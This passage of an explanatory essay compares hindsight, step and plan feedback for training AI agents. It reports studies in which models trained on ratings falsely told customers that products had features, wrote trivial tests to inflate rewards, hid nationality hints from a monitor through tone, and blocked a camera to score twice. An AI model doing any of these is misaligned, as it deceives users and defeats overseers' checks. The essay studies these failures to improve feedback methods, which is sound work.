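In one of their examples, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture. Televisions A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) have it. The shop's data don't give the resolution of television B ($1,010). The table covers the case where B turns out not to have 8K.

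| Decision | True utility |
|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 0 |
| Buy B | −1 |
| Buy A | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Buy C | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and she bought it. The one trained with partial hindsight recommended C.

If B had 8K, it would be the cheapest suitable television, so buying it would score 1 and buying C would score 1,010 / 1,438 = 0.70. At these prices, buying B has the higher expected utility only if its chance of having 8K is above about 87%. The chatbot had no information to justify that much confidence.

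### What the chatbots learned

The table shows average results in the simulated shop for Llama-2-7B, trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Measure | Immediate ratings | Partial hindsight | Partial hindsight, smaller simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's rating | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| True utility | −0.71 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. On average, the customers would have done better to buy nothing. Yet they rated this chatbot the equivalent of 4.9 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the one trained with partial hindsight.

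A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what a chatbot trained on immediate ratings says about the cheapest product. The researchers varied only the shop's data on the feature the customer wanted. Training raised the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature from 20.9% to 84.5% when the data didn't mention it, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the data listed it as absent. The researchers also estimated the chatbot's internal beliefs with multiple-choice questions, and concluded that training had changed what it told customers more than what it represented as true.

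Partial hindsight can miss a false claim about an option the customer didn't choose, as another of the paper's examples shows. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which dishwashers A ($950) and B ($770) both had. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told her that only A was suitable, so she bought it and got a utility of 770 / 950 = 0.81. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, but the chatbot's claim was also false. A customer with partial hindsight would have no reason to complain, because her dishwasher has the racks she wanted and she never finds out about B. Full hindsight would reveal the cheaper option.

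### The same people before and after the result

The researchers then had 200 people each do one of ten shopping tasks with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, trained either on immediate ratings or with partial hindsight. Each person asked the chatbot about the feature they needed or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

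| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, so they would have given a developer no reason to prefer either. The second ratings differed by more than a point and favoured the chatbot whose customers made better decisions. Asking again clearly improved the feedback for choosing between these two chatbots.

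The first ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005), but not detectably for the other (p = 0.47). A rating given before the result is known can be useful when the chatbot's advice is honest, because the customer then has a realistic idea of what she is getting.

The experiment provides less evidence about using people's second ratings for training, because neither chatbot learned from them and all the training ratings came from Llama-3.1-70B. To check whether Llama could substitute for people, Liang and colleagues wrote ten scenarios with a choice between two shops and asked 30 people about each. Llama agreed with the majority in all ten, and 95% of its actions matched people's. But a model that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still have about an 11% chance of matching it in all ten. Majority votes also don't show how much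 individuals disagreed, which matters if the simulated customer is meant to represent one particular person.

Hindsight is also unusually easy in the shop, because the result is a single fact that buyers learned within a five-minute study, while they still remembered the conversation. A real customer may discover after three years that her television is unreliable, and by then may not remember who recommended it. The study also provides little evidence about outcome bias, because it mostly tested whether a product had the promised feature.

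People who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating, so they couldn't find out if a chatbot had wrongly told them that no product was suitable. The utility rule also doesn't penalise this mistake much, since buying nothing scores 0 even when a suitable product was available.

The significance tests probably overstate the evidence. The chatbots' answers were written in advance, so the ten people who did the same task with the same chatbot saw answers from the same small set. The experiment is therefore closer to a comparison of ten pairs of conversations than to 200 independent tests. The advantage was consistent across the ten tasks, but all the tasks came from the same artificial shop.

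### What a wrong simulator would do

Random errors in the simulator would make training less efficient but wouldn't necessarily change what the chatbot learns. If the simulator gets 20% of results wrong for every product, the average score for an unsuitable product rises from −1 to −0.6, and the average for the best suitable product falls from 1 to 0.6. The suitable product still scores higher, so the chatbot should learn to recommend it, given enough data. This may be why the smaller, less accurate simulator, which was the chatbot's own underlying model, still gave a positive true utility of 0.12.

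Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose the simulator wrongly predicts that every cheap television has 8K resolution. The chatbot can get better ratings by steering customers towards products that the simulator overrates, so training would reward it for recommending cheap televisions. This could happen even if, as Liang and colleagues argue, the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions because its advice can't affect them.

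In the kitchen example, a simulator that wrongly predicts lasagne will brown nicely at 250°C would show the evaluator a perfect dinner. If she had to predict the result herself, she might doubt the temperature. The simulated dinner would remove that doubt, so she would confidently rate the action "good" and train the robot to burn the lasagne.

A simulator for advice also has to predict what people will do with it, which language models don't always do well. *TellOnce* (2026), a project on coding agents, compared a simulated user's feedback with real corrections by five AI researchers, using 357 moments when a researcher had corrected the agent and 433 when they hadn't. The simulated user's feedback captured the preference behind the real corrections only about two thirds of the time.

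A simulated customer must also be able to hold a false belief, or the simulation will underestimate the damage done by bad advice. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested a similar ability by having language models play students with a particular misconception. A faithful simulated student should respond more to feedback that addresses its misconception than to feedback about a different one. The models responded almost equally to both, because they tended to drop the misconception and solve the problem again. If a simulated customer similarly rejects false claims that a real customer would believe, training may not penalise those claims enough.

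Comparing simulations with records of real behaviour can reveal such errors. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) starts with a written description of a user, has several language models simulate that user, and compares the simulated conversations with the real one. Another model then rewrites the description to correct the differences. The paper calls these comparisons "hindsight feedback", although they correct the simulator and don't train the agent.

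### When people don't recognise a bad result

Knowing the result doesn't improve feedback if people fail to recognise that the result is bad. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. A language model flagged conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a suspicion without evidence or writing a complete message to an ex-partner. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average.

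Ratings were substantially below average in conversations where users had acted on the advice in ways they regretted, or had adopted the assistant's value judgements. But they were above average where users had come to believe something false. Someone who sends a message on the assistant's advice and gets an angry reply knows that something went wrong, while a user who has accepted a conspiracy theory may feel that the assistant has explained everything. Asking that user again a month later might get the same thumbs up.

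These figures don't come from the same people rating twice. The analysis also used signs of regret to identify some of the harmful cases, so low ratings in those cases partly reflect how the researchers sorted the conversations. The pattern for false beliefs is harder to explain by this sorting, and it limits hindsight ratings even with a better simulator or a longer wait.

Sharma and colleagues suggest training on users' long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction. They also cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use that found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being, which suggests that satisfied users aren't necessarily better off.

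### Training on what users do next

Some developers train agents on real users' reactions instead of simulated ones. Cursor, a programming software company, does this with its coding agent, Composer. In a test on live users, Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, according to Cursor's figures as reported by Daily Dose of DS, a data science site.

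Whether users keep code is a kind of hindsight signal, because they have had some time to find out if it works. But they also keep code when they haven't noticed its defects. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, most silent defects went unfixed. The feedback also arrives fairly soon, since most interactions with Composer are still short. Cursor says it plans to learn from longer ones.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward didn't penalise code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward. The shop has a similar gap, since a customer who buys nothing never gets a bad product. Any system that learns only from visible results needs some way to account for the harm of doing nothing.

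### Learning from settled outcomes

Developers can also use recorded events to give agents real results without the wait. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays weeks of news, market prices and social media posts on a simulated clock. An agent sees only what was public at each moment, and it can learn from a result once the clock reaches the time when that result became known.

In one task, the agent watches ten Reddit forums for 30 simulated days and recommends new posts that it expects to become popular, meaning that they get at least 50 comments within 24 hours. Early recommendations earn more, and a recommendation made six hours after posting earns nothing. Jin and colleagues tried two ways of learning from the results:

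- **Outcome memory:** After each simulated day, the software adds a summary of the agent's past choices and their results to the information it works from.
- **Best of three:** Three copies of the agent start at the same time. Each day, only the recommendations of the copy with the best results so far count, and the software removes weaker copies on days 2 and 7.

The researchers tested both methods with two language models and three ways for the agent to decide when to wake up and check the forums. Choosing the best of three raised the average score in all six combinations, by 6.7 points out of 100 on average. Memory raised it in five and lowered it in one, but its average gain was slightly larger at 8.2 points. Each combination had only three to six runs, and scores varied a lot between them, so the difference between the two methods may be due to chance.

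Choosing the best copy helped because many agents settled on a bad routine early and kept to it. One agent that checked the forums only every 12 hours scored 5.5, compared with 38 for runs that checked every six. An agent that checks too rarely soon has a worse record than the others, so the software could choose the best copy without identifying which decision was responsible. In a second task, predicting sudden price movements from the news, agents didn't have this problem, and neither method helped consistently.

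None of this is human feedback, because a formula scores the agents by counting comments or tracking prices, and no evaluator judges whether a recommendation was good. The scores can reflect that a post attracted 50 comments but not whether it was worth reading. The software changes only what the agents remember or which copy of an agent it uses, so their underlying models stay the same.

Replaying recorded events also works only when the agent's choices wouldn't have changed what happened. For example, a simulated recommendation can't change how many people commented on a Reddit post in April 2026. But a recording of a lasagne baked at 250°C can't show how it would have turned out at 180°C, so the kitchen robot would still need to use a simulator or bake a second lasagne.

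## Should people judge the plan, each step or the final result?

By the time an evaluator sees the final result, it may be too late to fix it. If she also judges the plan and each step, she can do so while there is still time to change them. A judgement at one stage can also catch mistakes that judgements at the other stages miss.

| What the evaluator judges | What she can catch | What she can miss |
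|---|---|---|
| The plan, before the robot starts | A wrong temperature, a forgotten ingredient, an assumption she can correct | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, and anything the plan leaves out |
| Each step, as it happens | A dial set to the wrong number, an action she never agreed to | Effects she can't foresee, and steps that look fine singly but don't add up to a good dinner |
| The result, once the robot serves dinner | Burnt or raw food, whatever the cause | Which step was to blame, and risks that did no harm this time |

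The main argument for judging results is that they can expose errors nobody foresaw. Suppose the oven runs 60°C hotter than its dial shows. The evaluator approves a plan to bake at 180°C, watches the robot set the dial correctly, and then finds the top of the lasagne burnt. Checking the plan or the steps more carefully would not have revealed the fault. Seeing the results can also correct an evaluator who misjudges long-term effects. She can also recognise a burnt lasagne without knowing how to bake one.

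### Good decisions with bad luck

The main argument against judging results is that luck can make a sound decision end badly or a poor one end well. For example, a lasagne baked at 180°C might turn out well nine times in ten, failing only when the thermostat sticks. At 250°C, it might turn out well only twice in ten, when a fuse blows before the top burns. The table shows the expected results for 100 dinners at each temperature.

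| Decision | Good dinner | Burnt dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision: 180°C | 90 (the setting worked) | 10 (bad luck with the thermostat) |
| Bad decision: 250°C | 20 (good luck with the fuse) | 80 (the setting burnt it) |

An evaluator who rates only the dinner will punish the right setting, 180°C, 10 times in 100 and reward the wrong one, 250°C, 20 times in 100. But if "good" counts as 1 and "bad" as −1, the average rating is still higher for 180°C (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8) than for 250°C (0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6). Over many dinners the robot will therefore learn to use 180°C, although luck slows its training.

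Luck matters more when there are few dinners. After one dinner at each temperature, there is a 72% chance that 180°C has the higher rating, a 26% chance that the ratings are equal, and a 2% chance that 250°C has the higher rating.

Rare disasters are a harder case. Suppose the robot leaves a towel beside the hob, which starts a fire once in 100 dinners. There is an 82% chance that 20 dinners pass without a fire, and people rating only the results of those dinners would not object to the towel. Someone watching the steps could object on the first evening, but a robot trained only on results could not learn that the towel was dangerous until it caused a fire.

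### How the result changes people's view of the decision

An algorithm can average out luck, but an evaluator who has seen the result may no longer be able to judge the decision separately from it. This outcome bias can also distort people's comparisons of clips.

The classic evidence comes from *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). In its first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart operation that would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Although the students were told to judge the thinking behind the decision, they gave the physician's decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

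Across all the matched cases, decisions with good results scored 0.70 points higher. The same students rated both versions of each case, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the gap smaller. When the researchers asked eight of the students whether results should count, seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too.

Another of the five experiments compared reactions to a good decision with a bad result and a bad decision with a good result. In it, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of them both, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In two of the versions, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched, drawing two red cards in one version and two black cards in the other. Switching makes sense after a black card,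 which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but not after a red card, so the classmate who lost both times had decided better. Of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and one became less willing. Among those who read about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. If the evaluator couldn't see the dial, a burnt dinner is good evidence of where the robot set it. Baron and Hershey removed this reason for relying on the result by telling people everything the decision-maker knew. They use "outcome bias" to mean the influence a result still has when it gives no further information about the decision.

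*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating. People rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Only 44 people said that the result probably or definitely shouldn't count, and they too gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others thought that it should count, so they might not consider their ratings mistaken.

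The replication used a single case, and no group rated the decision without knowing the result, so we can't tell whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. Neither study involved artificial agents, but there is no obvious reason why people would judge a robot more fairly than a physician. If the evaluator rates the dial setting after tasting the lasagne, her rating will partly reflect how good the dinner was, so she should record her judgement of the step before tasting it. Warning her about the bias probably won't be enough, because many people showed it despite believing that results shouldn't count.

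### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Researchers have compared step-based and result-based training most thoroughly in mathematics, where a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Training that checks only the answer will reward the model for a bad decision that turned out well by luck.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on primary-school word problems. Some versions learned only from whether the final answer was right. Others first learned to imitate human-written solutions. For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. The researchers trained one kind of reward model on final answers and another on step ratings from annotators, who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560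 solutions.

| What the model learned from | How the software picked a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
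| Human solutions | Reward model trained on step ratings | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models that learned from feedback on final answers solved almost as many problems as models that learned from feedback on each step, but more of their right answers came from faulty steps. A pupil who copied their working would learn those mistakes, and someone who checked only the answers would not notice them.

Most of this gap, though, comes from imitating human solutions rather than from rating steps. Among the models that had learned from human solutions, training the reward model on step ratings instead of final answers lowered the share of faulty reasoning only from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference much smaller than the disagreement between annotators. One reason may be that the reward model trained on final answers had also learned something about steps. Its predictions matched people's step ratings better than they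 matched the final answers it was trained on. This surprised the researchers, who warn that it may be specific to these problems.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) found a clearer advantage for judging steps on harder, competition-level problems. In its most direct comparison, a large reward model replaced human raters and labelled the same solutions either step by step or as a whole. A third set of labels came from checking only the final answer. Reward models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, followed by those trained on whole-solution labels and then those trained on final-answer checks. The paper cautions that wrong reasoning may reach the right answer unusually often on these problems, so the comparison between step labels and whole-solution labels is fairer.

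Since then, researchers have extended step ratings to science, medicine and, in *BioPRM* (2026), biology laboratory protocols. Much of the labelling is now automatic because human step ratings are expensive. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that learned step raters typically fail on problems harder than those they trained on, and do worse there than a general language model simply told to criticise each step. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a model trained directly on these raters' scores can learn to exploit their errors without reasoning any better.

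Training on results has also continued, often with automatic checks such as unit tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that such checks encourage models to guess answers and make up the reasoning. However, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for correctly judging whether a whole solution is right can get better at spotting faulty steps. This fits Uesato and colleagues' surprising result, and it means that training a model to check steps doesn't always require step ratings.

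These findings may not apply to agents. An annotator can see that 7 × 8 = 54 is wrong without reading further, but whether an agent should open a particular web page depends on what happens next. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers who train step raters for agents therefore have to estimate a step's correctness from eventual outcomes. Rating a step this way also involves judging the final result.

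### Training on forecasts instead of results

Bringing the final result back into the evaluation can be dangerous if the agent can influence how that result looks. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines steps in a way its designers wouldn't want and gets a high reward that no single step would have earned. Suppose the kitchen robot dims the lights and then serves a burnt lasagne. Dimming the lights earns nothing by itself, and the evaluator would reject a burnt lasagne in good light, but the two steps together earn a good rating.

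An ordinary reinforcement learner counts later rewards, so it can learn to dim the lights because of the rating that follows. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

reward now + the evaluator's estimate of how much this step helps.

Suppose dinners average 0.6 points with the lights on and 0.9 with the lights dimmed. An ordinary learner will dim them. Under MONA, the evaluator might think that checking the oven adds 0.3 points and dimming the lights adds nothing, so the robot checks the oven. This works even if she doesn't suspect a trick, as long as she sees no reason to approve of dimming the lights.

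TAMER has the same one-step horizon, but Knox and Stone chose it to make human signals easier to learn from, while Farquhar and colleagues chose it to stop the agent from learning strategies the evaluator doesn't understand.

The MONA paper tests the idea in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An automatic judge rewarded the tests for being correct but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, for example by giving them all the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests it hadn't written. The model trained with MONA had a lower reward but wrote better programs.

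In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the new text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through tone, such as by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's decisions changed too. The model trained with MONA made decisions that didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

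The monitor had less effect than one might expect. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid its hints. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for pushing a box into the hole, and the run ended when the camera saw a box go in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push in both and score twice. With a one-step horizon and perfect forecasts, it pushed in one box, as intended. As the forecasts became less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with very inaccurate forecasts, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

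The experiments support the claim that a short horizon removes the incentive for multi-step exploits. But software supplied the ratings and forecasts in all three settings, so the experiments don't test whether people can forecast the value of a step well enough to train a useful agent.

### Forecasts or simulated results?

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version of the loan task in which approval of each rewriting depended on its result. A frozen model made a decision from the rewritten application, and the quality of that decision became the rating. The agent went back to hinting at nationality, even though it still learned from one step at a time.

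With the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues propose, a simulated result can reward the first half of a multi-step exploit just as a real result can. MONA, the method Farquhar and colleagues propose, can't prevent exploits that fit into one step, such as the false claim about a television that earned a chatbot good ratings in the simulated shop. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agent still gains from making a step look more promising than it is. They recommend combining forecasts with other methods that help people judge single steps.

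The choice depends on which kind of failure is more likely. For a shop assistant that gives one piece of advice, the main risk is that the customer forecasts the outcome wrongly, so showing her the result helps. A software agent that takes hundreds of steps has many chances to affect its own tests, logs or cameras, which makes the result less trustworthy.

### What happens to good steps that nobody understands?

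An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good step if the evaluator doesn't recognise its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An evaluator forecasting the move's value would have rated it poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

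The researchers accept this drawback and argue that Go is a special case because its rules define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins must be good. When the reward is imperfect, a surprisingly high score may come from a brilliant strategy or from an exploit, and people may be unable to tell which. They also point out that judging a plan is usually easier than devising one, so an agent can still become better than its evaluator.

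The MONA researchers also suggest ways to improve the evaluator's forecasts. The agent could explain its step, or the evaluator could consult a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But explanations give the agent a chance to persuade the evaluator, and traders who notice an exploit might bet on the high reward it will bring. In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and preferred closer monitoring, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

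This is a fair answer for brilliant moves, which are rare, but it is less reassuring for ordinary steps that look wrong to a beginner. In Mountain Car, a MONA agent would never get out of the valley if its evaluator disapproved of driving away from the goal, whereas ratings of the result would eventually favour a car that got out. A kitchen robot that lets a lasagne rest for 15 minutes before cutting it might have the same trouble if its evaluator thinks it is wasting time.

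### What happened when people checked plans and steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how much people contribute during planning and execution. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote plans for six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. The study divided 248 participants recruited online into four groups. One could edit the plan, one could approve or change each action, one could do both, and one could do neither.

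| What people could change | Average plan quality (1 to 5) | Correct results, all tasks | Currency exchange (flawed plan) | Alarms (sound plan) | Trip to Japan (sound plan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Steps | 3.8 | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Plan | 3.6 | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Plan and steps | 3.7 | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

Overall success rates didn't differ significantly, but the stage at which people could help depended on the task. The currency plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it dropped one. People could fix this only by editing the plan, and few did. The trip plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who checked the steps could catch this. The alarm plan was correct from the start, and editing it did more harm than good.

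Letting people edit the plans didn't make their trust more accurate either. In the group that couldn't change anything, 79% to 90% of people trusted each flawed plan, and 81% to 94% trusted each sound one. He and colleagues think that the clear, orderly layout made even flawed plans look plausible, much as a reasonable process reassured reviewers of finished runs.

They measured trust by asking people whether carrying out the plan could produce a correct result, but they scored the answers against experts' ratings of the plan. The scores therefore show how well people recognised a good plan, not how well they predicted the result. In a credit card task, the plan was flawed, so people who trusted it counted as mistaken, although the agent got the right result 78% of the time without help. In the trip task, people who trusted the plan counted as correct, although the agent succeeded only 6%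 of the time without help. Even with a top-rated plan, 235 of 717 runs ended in a wrong result.

People also found the work more demanding when they had to check plans or steps, and they felt less confident. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, so the success rates don't apply to current agents. If an agent planned better, people would have fewer mistakes to fix and more chances to make a good plan worse. The participants were steering the agent, not training it, so the study doesn't show what an agent would learn from their approvals.

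### When each stage is worth judging

Checking the plan makes most sense when the agent's actions are hard or impossible to undo and the important decisions are written down in advance. It requires an evaluator who knows enough to recognise a bad plan and an agent that keeps to the plan she approved. Since editing made sound plans worse, it may be safer to let the evaluator reject a plan or ask about it before inviting her to rewrite it.

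Step ratings work best when the evaluator can tell whether a step is right or wrong without knowing what follows, as in school mathematics. They are also better when the danger is a rare disaster, as with the towel by the hob, or when an agent could tamper with the evidence of its success. They work poorly when good steps look bad to the evaluator, or when there are so many steps that she stops reading carefully, as reviewers of long traces often do.

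The final result should count most when it arrives soon, is easy to check and hard to fake, and when the agent repeats the task often enough for luck to average out. Most of these conditions hold for making a lasagne, but almost none hold for giving career advice.

If an evaluator judges more than one stage, the cases where her judgements conflict are especially useful. Suppose she approves of 180°C and the dinner burns. Dinners burn by chance one time in ten, so one burnt dinner could easily be bad luck. Three in a row would happen by chance only once in 1,000 times, so she should check the oven with a thermometer. If it runs hot, she has a reason to approve of a lower setting. She should be more careful when a step she doesn't understand keeps leading to good ratings. If she starts approving of dimmed lights only because the dinners seem better afterwards, the agent can again use the exploit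 that her forecasts were supposed to prevent.
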